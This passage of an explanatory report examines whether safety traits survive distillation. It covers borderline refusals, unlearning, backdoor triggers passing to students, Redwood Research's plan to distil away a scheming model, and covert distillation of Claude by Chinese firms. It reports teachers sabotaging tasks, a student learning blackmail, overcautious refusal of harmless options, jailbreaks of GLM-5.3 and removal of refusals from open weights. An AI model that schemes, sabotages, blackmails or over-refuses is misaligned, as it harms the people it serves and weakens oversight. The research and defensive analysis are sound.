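| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on all the answers raised Gemma's rate of harmful answers by 16.6 points, although its teacher was safer than any of the students. Four more runs with different random seeds gave increases of about 14 to 15 points. Qwen's smaller rise also appeared in every run. Llama's rise did not appear in every run, and its average rate over four runs was close to its rate before training. However, in three of those runs Llama gave fewer safe answers than before, because more of its output was invalid.

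The damage also occurred without LoRA and in two of three larger models. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights, its rate was 19.8%. The rate rose from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama-2-13B and from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B, but by less than a percentage point for Qwen3-14B.

### Borderline refusals

Gemma-3-12B classified 57% of the teacher's answers as simple refusals and 33% as borderline, meaning that they were technically safe but discussed the dangerous or sensitive subject in some depth. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, for example, o1-mini wrote several paragraphs that mentioned motorways and employment but insisted that these could not be separated from genocide. After training, Gemma answered in a similar tone but listed antisemitism among the ideas that had appealed to Germans.

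A student can learn the structure of its teacher's answers without all of the judgment behind them. o1-mini is a reasoning model and may work out how far it can safely go before it answers, but the student sees only the answer. From this it can learn to respond to sensitive questions with a long, balanced, informative answer that ends in a warning. If it responds to a request for a weapon in the same way, it gives harmful instructions with a disclaimer. For example, when asked in Korean about sending anthrax by post, the trained Llama described precautions for handling the letter and then advised against doing anything illegal, whereas o1-mini had refused.

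Training on simple refusals brought Llama and Qwen below their original rates and reduced Gemma's increase by more than half. Borderline answers are therefore a plausible cause of much of the damage. But the filter also removed another 10% of the answers, a category covering both nonsense and open compliance, and cut the dataset from 28,190 examples to 16,115. To isolate the effect of the borderline answers, an experimenter would have to remove only those and compare the student with one trained on a random sample of the same size.

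Even when trained only on the simple refusals that passed the filter, Gemma complied with harmful requests more than twice as often as it did before training. All three students also got worse at GSM8K's grade-school math problems. Llama's accuracy fell from 70% to 63% with the full data and to 61% with simple refusals. This decline in an unrelated skill suggests that some of the lost safety was general drift from training on a narrow kind of text.

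Improved fluency also raised the measured rate of harmful answers in at least one case. Qwen initially gave mostly invalid answers in Swahili, a language missing from the training data. After training, fewer of its Swahili answers were nonsense and correspondingly more were harmful. Its tendency to refuse harmful requests in Swahili may have changed little, since a model can't comply without writing a coherent answer.

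### What a distiller has to include

Bianchi and colleagues succeeded with a few hundred harmful prompts, while Zhang and colleagues failed with 28,000. One difference is that Bianchi's team started from a base model with almost no refusals to lose. They also reviewed the GPT-3.5 answers by hand and mixed them with 20,000 ordinary instructions. So the answers matter at least as much as the prompts. A distiller who wants refusals has to check that the teacher really refused. Wording the refusals uniformly probably helps too, as it did when ten identical refusals taught a student to censor the topic of Taiwan.

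The wording of the prompts also matters, because a student trained to refuse harmful prompts in one style may still comply with those in another. Bianchi and colleagues wrote their harmful requests both as questions, such as how to break into a house, and as instructions, such as to write a guide to doing so. Students trained to refuse the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than students trained to refuse the instructions. Even the student trained without safety examples tended to disagree with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it would write an argument for the claim when told to.

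The distiller also needs harmless prompts, particularly ones that sound dangerous. After training on 2,000 safety examples, Bianchi and colleagues' model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of a set of innocent questions, such as where to shoot a photo. Examples of the teacher answering such questions would show the student when not to refuse. Ordinary harmless instructions may not be enough, because the model had also trained on 20,000 of them.

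If the student is already post-trained, the distiller also has to offset the way the rest of the data weakens its refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, with and without safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues. The share of highly harmful answers was 5.5% before fine-tuning, 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca alone, 19.7% with 500 safety examples added, and 22.1% with 1,000. A few hundred examples did not replace the much more extensive training that had taught the original model to refuse.

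Harmful prompts alone can strengthen refusals under tighter control. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, used just 100 of them. Their teacher was a copy of the student with the refusal direction added to its activations, so that it refused everything. They used on-policy distillation, but the loss covered only 50 tokens, those whose probability the refusal direction most consistently raised:

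L = Σ_{a∈S} p_student(a) log [p_student(a) / p_teacher(a)]

Here S is the set of 50 tokens. Leaving all other tokens out of the loss limits the effect on the student's ordinary writing. Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate over seven safety tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and its average score on general abilities stayed at 69%. Llama-3-8B's attack success rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. The main tests did not include innocent questions that sound harmful, where a teacher that refuses everything would be most likely to cause trouble.

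This method amplifies a distinction the student already makes between harmful and harmless requests, so it would have little to amplify in a base model with no refusal direction. It also doesn't copy another developer's rules about what to refuse. To make the student refuse the same requests as a particular teacher, the distiller still has to collect that teacher's responses to both the requests it refuses and the ones it answers.

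## Distrusted teachers: hidden behaviour that the prompts do not trigger

A developer may want a model's skills but distrust its behaviour, perhaps because the model came from an unknown source or learned to cheat during training. If the model misbehaves only in certain situations, the developer could distil it on prompts that never create those situations, so that the training data contains only good answers. Whether the student then behaves well everywhere depends mostly on the model it starts from and on how similar the prompts are to the situations they avoid.

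### Suppressing a skill before distillation

Unlearning methods train a model to stop showing a skill, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, but a little further training usually brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied whether a student of such a model would also have the hidden skill.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then suppressed its Korean. One of their three suppression methods taught the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens whenever the text was Korean. A student with random initial weights then learned to match the suppressed model's token probabilities on the original mixture of English and Korean text. In a second experiment, with slightly larger models, they suppressed multiplication and division but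 kept addition and subtraction.

To find out whether the skill was really gone, they trained each model on it again for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens for Korean). They tried ten learning rates and, at each stage, used the result from whichever rate had restored the most skill. The suppressed models recovered quickly. Their students recovered much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never trained on the skill.

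The protection depended on how well the suppression had worked. After the even-predictions method, the arithmetic teacher solved about 80% of addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of the others. After another method, it solved 62% and 6.8%, and distillation helped less.

These students were trained on Korean text, but their targets were the teacher's nearly uniform predictions, which contain almost no information about Korean. Leaving Korean out of the data would presumably have had a similar effect on a student that started with random weights.

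### Why a fresh student matters

Another of their experiments used a teacher trained only on English, so it had no hidden Korean to pass on. One student started from random weights and the other from the model that knew Korean. Both learned to match the teacher's predictions almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. Yet the student that had once known Korean relearned it far faster than the other student or the teacher learned it.

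Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs and still differ in what they can easily relearn. A model that knows Korean can probably match the teacher by blocking the skill just before it reaches the output, which leaves most of the knowledge in place, while a randomly initialised student has no such knowledge to block. A copy of the suspect model would be an even worse choice of student, because it already gives the teacher's good answers on the chosen prompts, so training on those answers would hardly change it.

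A fresh student is expensive, since it has to learn everything else again. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights instead of replacing them:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_teacher + αβN

Here N is a set of random weights, β sets their scale, and α controls the damage. With both at 1, the student starts out completely random. A higher α made the skill harder to relearn but required longer distillation. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% as much compute. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires labels for all of it.

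The procedure worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, where it targeted knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. It made this knowledge harder to restore, but it lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too briefly, on text amounting to 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

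A hidden disposition may be harder to keep out of the student than a hidden skill. A model needs a lot of Korean text to learn Korean, whereas Tang and Yen changed their teachers' readiness to accept human harm with 22 short sentences. A student that already knows from pretraining what deception is might need only a little more training to practise it.

### Backdoors and their triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model to appear only after a trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Backdoors are a convenient stand-in for hidden misbehaviour because the experimenter knows exactly when they should appear.

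De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, first tested six existing backdoors that made Llama-2 models comply with harmful requests. They used each backdoored model as a teacher and trained a student on its token probabilities, with Alpaca's everyday instructions as the prompts. When the trigger was present, the teachers complied with 10% to 93% of harmful requests and the students with less than 6%. The words in these triggers appeared in at most about 1% of the instructions, so the students had little chance to learn how the teacher reacted to them.

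Backdoors transferred much better when the trigger had several parts that occurred separately in the prompts. The complete trigger was still rare enough for the teacher's answers to look normal. But each part slightly shifted the teacher's probabilities towards the hidden behaviour, and the student learned these shifts. Transfer was stronger when more of the prompts contained at least one part.

The table shows how often models displayed two such hidden behaviours, in percent.

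| Hidden behaviour | Teacher and student | Teacher, no trigger | Teacher, trigger | Student, no trigger | Student, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B | 4.3 | 98.4 | 45.3 | 63.3 |
| | Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-7B | 3.1 | 96.3 | 5.1 | 25.3 |
| | Llama-2-7B to Mistral-7B | 4.0 | 98.1 | 21.1 | 20.7 |
| Answering in French | Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B | 2.8 | 82.9 | 1.7 | 49.7 |
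| | Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-7B | 4.1 | 89.8 | 1.9 | 62.8 |
| | Llama-2-7B to Mistral-7B | 4.1 | 89.8 | 3.3 | 68.6 |

The habit of answering in French stayed hidden in the students, and it passed from Llama to a model from another company. Students often complied with harmful requests even without the trigger. The Qwen student complied with 45% of harmful requests that lacked it, although its teacher refused nearly all of them. Drift may account for part of this. In De Muri and colleagues' main experiment, which used newer Llama models, students of an unmodified teacher complied with about 10% of harmful requests, and with about 20% when the distillation prompts were mathematics problems.

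### Text, probabilities and rare triggers

A distiller who gets only the teacher's text seems much better protected than one who gets its token probabilities. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* used 3,000 everyday questions to distill teachers that refused prompts containing a trigger made of common words. Students trained on token probabilities refused between 19% and 85.5% of prompts with the trigger, while students trained on text refused at most 3%.

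In the same experiments, text did carry another hidden property, the effect of training the teacher on a test. A smaller Qwen student that saw only number sequences from a teacher trained on ARC-Challenge, a science test, scored 56.3% on that test. The student of a teacher without this training scored 47.4%. Training on a test can change a model's outputs on all kinds of prompts, whereas a well-made backdoor barely changes them until the trigger appears.

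Training on token probabilities sometimes transferred rare triggers as well, contrary to De Muri and colleagues' first result. After distillation, a Gemma-4B student refused 42–46% of prompts containing any of three strings that would rarely appear in everyday questions, compared with 4–6% before. The teacher and student started from the same weights, which may have helped, although De Muri and colleagues' Llama-2 students were also closely related to their teachers. The Gemma figures appear to come from single training runs, so they need repeating.

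Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, found no transfer of a rare trigger when the prompts never contained it. Their teachers, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, refused when they saw a certain two-letter string. The students were smaller models from the same families and trained partly on token probabilities. The measure was selectivity:

S = refusal rate with the trigger − average refusal rate with six other strings

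Without triggered prompts in training, S was within 0.004 of zero in every family. But Sumit and colleagues counted a refusal only if it began with the teacher's exact words, so they may have missed some transfer. In the other study, a similar count gave 0% for every student, even the one that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts, because the students refused in their own words.

### Students with a different trigger

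When 150 of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, many students learned a backdoor, though it often differed from the teacher's. When the trigger always came at the end of the prompt, the Qwen teachers refused 99% of the time even after wrong strings. Their students refused 95% of the time after the trigger but only 44% after wrong strings. When the trigger appeared at random places, the Gemma students were less discriminating than their teachers, refusing 26% of prompts with a wrong string compared with 14%.

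The triggered examples can matter more than the teacher. Llama students trained on human-written answers plus the 150 refusals were almost as selective about a trigger at the end of the prompt as students of a backdoored teacher (0.89 and 0.91). A student can also lose part of a hidden behaviour and keep the rest almost intact. The Gemma teachers trained on end-of-prompt triggers also responded when the trigger appeared in the middle of the prompt, in 44% to 89% of cases, but their students, which had seen it only at the end, did so in 10% to 14%.

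A student that learns a backdoor from its teacher can also look safer than it did before distillation. Song and Zheng describe an on-policy experiment in which the teacher had a backdoor and the prompts included the trigger. The student learned to behave harmfully after the trigger, but it refused more of the harmful requests that came without it.

### The argument for distilling misalignment away

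Unlike a backdoor, misalignment that arises in training has no trigger that anyone chose. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a powerful model whose developer fears that it is scheming, which means pursuing its own aims while pretending to cooperate. It proposes training a weaker, trusted model on the powerful model's work. Redwood calls such techniques mildly to moderately promising.

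Strong models gain many of their skills through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Distilling those skills back into the original base model takes far less compute than the reinforcement learning did. Distilling what a model learned in pretraining takes more compute, and Redwood Research is unsure how much this would save over repeating the pretraining.

The student must also start without serious misalignment. Redwood Research considers this a good assumption for base models not much more powerful than today's.

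The developer needs data that shows the skills without the misbehaviour. The original training had to use whatever tasks taught the skills best, even if they also rewarded cheating. The finished model can produce examples on any prompts, so the developer can choose prompts on which it works honestly and discard any examples in which it still cheats.

Finally, this selection has to remove the cause of the misalignment. For instance, if the model began to scheme because training rewarded it for cheating, a student trained on honest solutions might gain the skills without starting to scheme.

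The original base model is the better student on grounds of cost and trust, but the suspect model was developed from the same weights. The shared-initialisation theorem therefore applies, and training the student to copy the suspect model's answers may pull it towards that model whatever the prompts are. A student with random weights avoids this but costs much more to train. A base model from another family also avoids it, though harm avoidance still passed between families in Tang and Yen's experiments.

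The assumption about the cause is weaker still. Askin and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing the episodes of cheating from the training data did not remove the misalignment that followed. Redwood Research also lists several ways the plan could fail. Some answers might contain sabotage too subtle to detect, or the teacher might have planted misleading examples. Even good answers might reveal enough about the teacher for the student to develop a similar internal structure. In the worst case, training tends to turn any sufficiently capable model into a schemer, and changing the examples would achieve little.

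Redwood Research also hopes distillation will help even if the misalignment transfers, by making it easier to see. The student has learned to predict what a schemer would write, but it may not have become one consistent schemer itself. Outside the situations it trained on, it might act like one possible schemer on one occasion and like another on the next, and some of these would choose clumsy strategies that people would notice. Redwood Research acknowledges that the student may instead imitate its teacher so exactly that it reproduces the teacher's rare failures.

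In backdoor experiments, De Muri and colleagues' Qwen student openly complied with harmful requests that its teacher refused, while their French-speaking students showed the backdoor behaviour only when triggered. These backdoors involve no planning, though, so they can't show whether a student would reproduce a scheming teacher's strategy.

### Weak or rare transfer

A student could inherit a weaker form of the teacher's misalignment. Suppose a teacher sabotages 1 task in 1,000 at random and its student 1 in 10,000. In a trial of 1,000 tasks, the teacher would have a 63% chance of committing sabotage at least once, but the student only about a 10% chance. Over a million tasks in real use, the student would still commit about 100 acts of sabotage, compared with the teacher's 1,000. That is a large improvement if each act does limited damage. If a single act could be disastrous, the developer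 has gained little and has a problem that is harder to notice.

Partial transfer is common in the experiments, and the part that transfers can follow a pattern. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, students misbehaved most on the kind of task on which their teacher had learned to misbehave, such as tutoring or giving advice. The subject mattered less. A developer who knew only that the teacher gave bad medical advice might therefore look for the problem only in medicine and miss it in financial advice.

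Misalignment that depends on circumstances may not occur at random either. A schemer might act only when it has access to valuable systems and believes that nobody is watching. That combination may be rare, but its parts are ordinary, since work as an agent often involves passwords, company emails and conflicting instructions. If the teacher's probabilities shift a little whenever one of these appears, each could act like a separate part of De Muri and colleagues' triggers. This is an inference from artificial backdoors, but the blackmail result also suggests it, because Nemotron learned to blackmail from Gemma's everyday answers even after Conmy removed the role-play prompts.

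Having another model answer those prompts did reduce blackmail. Redwood Research suggests a related method, in which the student trains on the distrusted teacher's outputs labelled as a potentially misaligned AI's work, and on outputs from a weaker, trusted model labelled as a fully aligned AI's work. A small amount of reinforcement learning under the aligned label would then teach the student to use its full skills in that role. But the student learned its most capable behaviour from the distrusted teacher, so rewarding capability could bring the scheming back.

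## Covert distillation of commercial models for their capabilities

American AI companies and US government agencies accuse several Chinese developers of secretly distilling commercial models to copy their skills. Anthropic, which makes Claude, argues that the resulting models have the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The accusers object to distillers who have no permission and hide who they are, not to distillation itself, which large developers routinely use on their own models.

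### What the distillers asked for

Anthropic's February 2026 announcement *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each one request and its answer) to three companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use, coordination of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer-use agents, computer vision |
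| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |

MiniMax sent nearly four fifths of the requests and DeepSeek about 1%. Most fit the description of capability-focused prompts. A typical one told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. A single request like this looks ordinary, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times.

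DeepSeek also used Claude to score answers against a list of criteria. Such scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the student writes the answers and Claude's scores determine which ones training encourages. In this setup the student doesn't train on Claude's wording, so Claude's values could influence it only through the scores, and strict criteria for correct reasoning allow little such influence.

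DeepSeek's remaining requests, which were unrelated to skill, asked Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks they were probably meant to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude to teach a habit that Claude hardly has, since Claude almost never asserted the Chinese government's position in the self-identification study. A student learns from the answers in its training data, regardless of how the teacher answers by default. Ten censored answers about Taiwan were enough to change Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so even a small part of 150,000 exchanges could matter.

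Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers. It attributes campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the table also gives daily averages. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot are based on the assumption that their totals cover all three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
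|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba wanted Claude's reasoning on software engineering and on long tasks for agents. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, turned public records of software vulnerabilities into hacking challenges, collected solutions from another American company's best model, and had Claude grade those solutions.

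The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published their own account in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Moonshot sought capabilities in software engineering and mathematics, and StepFun in coding and agent work. Some of the listed aims are much broader. DeepSeek wanted creative writing, legal work and coaching, and Alibaba wanted customer-service dialogue. Creative writing prompts allow many different good answers, and Draganov and colleagues found that prompts of this kind carried a planted preference most strongly.

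OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes activity from early July onwards targeting its models' protected reasoning. This is the text a model writes while working through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. In November OpenAI reported training copies of one student either on a strong teacher's full reasoning or on the summaries and final answers that users see, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The students trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. Reasoning may also carry more of the teacher's values, because that is where a teacher weighs a risk against a goal, but a comparison of skills can't show whether it does.

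### Requests from real users

Some of the prompts came from people who did not know they were contributing to distillation. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent Claude conversations that users were having with the companies' own models, then trained on Claude's answers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and passed the answers back to the customers, who believed that Moonshot's model, Kimi, had written them. Another developer, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude.

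DeepSeek picked out users of coding tools, so its relayed requests were probably mostly about programming. Moonshot relayed a very different request from a user whom Anthropic believes to be linked to the Chinese military, who wanted an analysis of surveillance footage that tracked a single person. Unlike an algebra problem, a request like that requires a model to decide whether to help. Anthropic doesn't report how Claude responded, but a student trained on the exchange would learn from either decision.

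Of the 10,000 general prompts that Google DeepMind used, 210 drew a refusal from at least one of the models it compared. At that rate, traffic of 300,000 requests would contain roughly 6,300 refusals. Bianchi and colleagues needed only 500 to 1,000 safety examples to make base LLaMA models much safer, though in a far smaller dataset. The real number of refusals could be much lower, because programming sessions rarely call for one and Moonshot may have discarded them. Still, a distiller who trains on real conversations without filtering them is extracting more than capabilities.

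### How far to trust the accusations

All the counts come from the companies making the accusations. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank that takes the threat seriously, calls them allegations that nobody has independently verified. It also reports that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about supplying AI chips. Anthropic based its February attributions on technical records that outsiders can't inspect, and in some cases on corroboration from other companies. OpenAI linked part of the campaign it reported to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence.

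Parts of the joint advisory are inconsistent. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used data from it for later versions, but the advisory doesn't distinguish those from the originals. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases for free. The agencies also state that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's September report describes campaigns against its Opus models. The only attempt on Fable it mentions was by Zhipu, which gave up.

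Exchange counts show how much these companies relied on Claude, but not how much of a student's training data Claude wrote. In ten days in June, Zhipu sent Claude over 3 million requests, and Anthropic believes that most of them were for cleaning up text Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba used Claude partly as an ordinary assistant for its engineers. Claude's share of the training data matters for the transfer of values, since Draganov and colleagues found that a planted preference depended more on the proportion of biased answers than on their number.

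The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI development. Nobody has measured how central it is, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes the same for China's AI sector as a whole. SCSP cautions that test scores can't separate copied progress from a company's own. On an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about 26 points in September 2023 and by about 3 in January 2025. The gap had widened to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore happened before or soon after late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns began.

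None of this casts doubt on the campaigns as a whole. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government describe similar behaviour by several of the same companies, and CNAS (2026), another American think tank, quotes a White House memorandum from April that makes the same general accusation. But the evidence that these companies collected answers from American models on a large scale is much stronger than the evidence that any particular trait of their own models came from those answers.

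### Three versions of the safeguards claim

Anthropic's wording on safeguards changed over the year. In February, it described illicitly distilled models as "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies build. In September, it stated without qualification that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to these models. In October, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said that companies had released such models "without proportionally robust safeguards".

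The October wording is the easiest to defend because it describes what developers have released and leaves open whether distillation weakened the safeguards or the developers never built strong ones. A developer's own model, trained on Claude's answers, never had Claude's safeguards, but the word "retain" in the February wording suggests that it had them and lost them.

Whether September's stronger claim is true depends on the safeguard. Anthropic protects Claude partly with classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous content and can block an exchange. A distiller can't copy a classifier from Claude's answers. When the classifier blocks a request, there is no answer to train on, and when it lets one through, Claude's answer is the same as it would have been without the classifier. A distiller could instead record which requests are blocked and use that record to train a new classifier.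 This would take many harmful prompts and a deliberate effort, so it wouldn't happen as a by-product of copying Claude's coding skills.

The teacher refuses some requests, but its answers to a set of coding problems contain hardly any refusals. The student therefore has to learn to refuse from its developer's own safety training, and training on harmless answers can weaken whatever refusals it already has. Zhipu's hacking challenges could have a stronger effect than ordinary coding problems, because the student trains on a capable model's attacks, while any challenge the teacher declined yields no solution to train on. The student could learn from this data to help with requests about breaking into systems, the field where Anthropic most wants its models to refuse, even if every challenge took place in a harmless practice environment.

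"Do not transfer" is probably too strong if it is meant to include dispositions. In Tang and Yen's experiments, a readiness to accept or avoid harm passed between model families through correct science solutions. Claude's dispositions have more opportunity to show in its solutions to agent tasks than in answers to science questions, because agents sometimes face ethical choices on the way to a solution. A filter that checks only for success would keep the solution whatever the agent chose.

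Anthropic also found in its own research that students of a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities from exchanges that contain little about either subject. Training can therefore affect behaviour on subjects the prompts barely cover, which seems to conflict with the claim that safeguards don't transfer. But capabilities could plausibly transfer this way without refusals. Fixing a program and planning an experiment both require long chains of reasoning, so training on one probably changes many of the weights that matter for the other, but neither gives any practice in declining a request. Dispositions that influence how a teacher reasons are more likely to transfer than refusals, since they can spread along with the reasoning.

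### GLM-5.3: strong skills, weak safeguards

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a useful case because Anthropic has described the skill Zhipu tried to copy, and several groups have tested the model and found it strong at hacking. In a September assessment, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), it completed 3 of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

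The evidence on safeguards comes from Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that attackers using simple techniques could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

This compares two products, not just two sets of weights. Claude's protections include classifiers outside the model, whereas anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can run it without them. Measuring how much of the difference comes from the models themselves would require attacking Claude with its classifiers switched off. Even then, open weights would still be a disadvantage, because anyone who has them can remove most refusals using the method of Arditi and colleagues.

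According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Zhipu says it trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said Zhipu was the first Chinese developer known to have publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. The screening and monitoring can protect only the copies that Zhipu or another careful operator runs. The refusal training is in the weights, so Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that it was not very robust.

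These results can't show why Zhipu's model is easy to misuse. Zhipu may have spent little on refusal training, or may have done it badly. Later training on skills may have weakened refusals that worked at first. The model may have learned to comply from the hacking solutions it imitated, or it may have picked up a general willingness to help from one of its teachers. Each of these would produce the same result, and only some involve distillation.

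The transfer fraction can't be calculated because the control student's figure is missing. To get it, Zhipu would have to retrain GLM-5.3 from the same base model with the same safety training, but with solutions from a different source. Nobody outside the company can do this. Comparing GLM-5.3 with a Chinese model whose developer did not distil would also reflect the other developer's safety training, and comparing it with an earlier GLM would also reflect everything Zhipu changed between versions. Irregular's other finding, that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, is hard to interpret for the same reason. The model could have picked up this disposition from a teacher, or it could be a flaw in Zhipu's own training.

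Anthropic and OpenAI are better placed to test the claim, because both have already trained students on the outputs of strong models to study the risk. Anthropic's September report describes only what such students can do. Measuring how often they refuse harmful requests and how they choose in ManagerBench would take little extra work. The experiment would need a control teacher with similar skills but different dispositions. Each student would also need the same safety training after distillation, since a commercial distiller would not release a model without any. If the two students then refused equally often but differed in ManagerBench, researchers would have to treat safeguards and dispositions as separate problems.

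### What a distiller may inherit

The distillers work at other companies and mostly start from their own base models, so hidden signals like those found in number sequences are unlikely to reach their students. Traits that pass between model families are the greater concern, and a company that only wanted a good coding agent would not want some of them.

A student may inherit excessive caution from its teacher. In ManagerBench, Claude Sonnet 4 usually gave up its target even to avoid damaging cheap objects, while GPT-4o often met its target even when doing so harmed people. Both models are on the agencies' lists of teachers for DeepSeek and Moonshot. A student that learned agent tasks mainly from Sonnet 4 might therefore turn down profitable options for trivial reasons, while a student of GPT-4o might accept risks to people that its developer would not have chosen. Tang and Yen's student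 models became more reluctant to damage objects as well as people, which is some evidence that the first outcome could occur.

A distiller's usual checks would probably miss such a change. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, these companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of the answers they collect, and use them to spot deliberate countermeasures. But such quality checks could not have distinguished Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher from their harm-avoiding one.

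Students can also end up calling themselves Claude, though this is weak evidence of distillation. A developer can easily notice this trait and train it away. The agencies report that MiniMax tried to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, believe that it was a MiniMax product. They give no reason, but one effect would be answers that don't mention Claude. A developer can remove a name this way because it knows what to look for, but it wouldn't know to look for a slight shift in how a model weighs risks.

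### Making good values travel with skills

A provider can't rely on its classifiers or refusals carrying over to a covert distiller's model, but it might have some success with dispositions. In Tang and Yen's main experiment, students of the harm-avoiding teacher were 7 to 13 points more harm-avoidant than students of the unmodified one, even though the data contained only correct solutions. A provider could go further and have its model show good judgement openly while completing the task, for example by keeping a security check and finding another way to make the program work. A filter that keeps only working programs would let these answers through, and the student would learn from direct demonstration.

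The accused companies collect answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which would weaken the effect because each provider's answers dilute the influence of the others. Dilution reduced the influence of Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher, and would presumably reduce a careful teacher's influence too. The distiller's further training of the student would also weaken the effect, although later safety training did not erase the teacher's influence in Tang and Yen's experiments.

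Distillers can also choose which teacher to copy. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried to distill hacking skills from Claude Fable, which has stricter safeguards in this area, and then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because Zhipu's employees judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Strict safeguards protected Fable's skills, but they also meant that Zhipu's student learned from more permissive teachers. A disposition that doesn't interfere with the distiller's tasks is more likely to reach the student, because the distiller has no reason to avoid a teacher that has it.

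The providers' defences would reduce the transfer of good values as well as skills. Anthropic reported in October that early evidence suggests new methods have cut the data distillers take from Claude by 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's equivalent figure for reasoning, a 10- to 100-fold reduction in the tokens taken. Claude now also summarises its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training. A summary may leave out the passages in which Claude weighs a harm, along with the steps that would teach a skill. The same omission may have affected Zhang and colleagues' students, which were trained on o1-mini's careful answers but none of its reasoning.

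Another proposed defence could itself do harm. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the stolen data less useful. If a provider did this by hiding faults in code, the data would resemble the insecure code that made one of Cloud and colleagues' teachers misaligned. A distiller who missed the faults might release a model that was more dangerous as well as worse at coding. Giving shorter answers or less explanation would also make the data less useful, but with less of this risk and less harm to ordinary customers mistaken for distillers.
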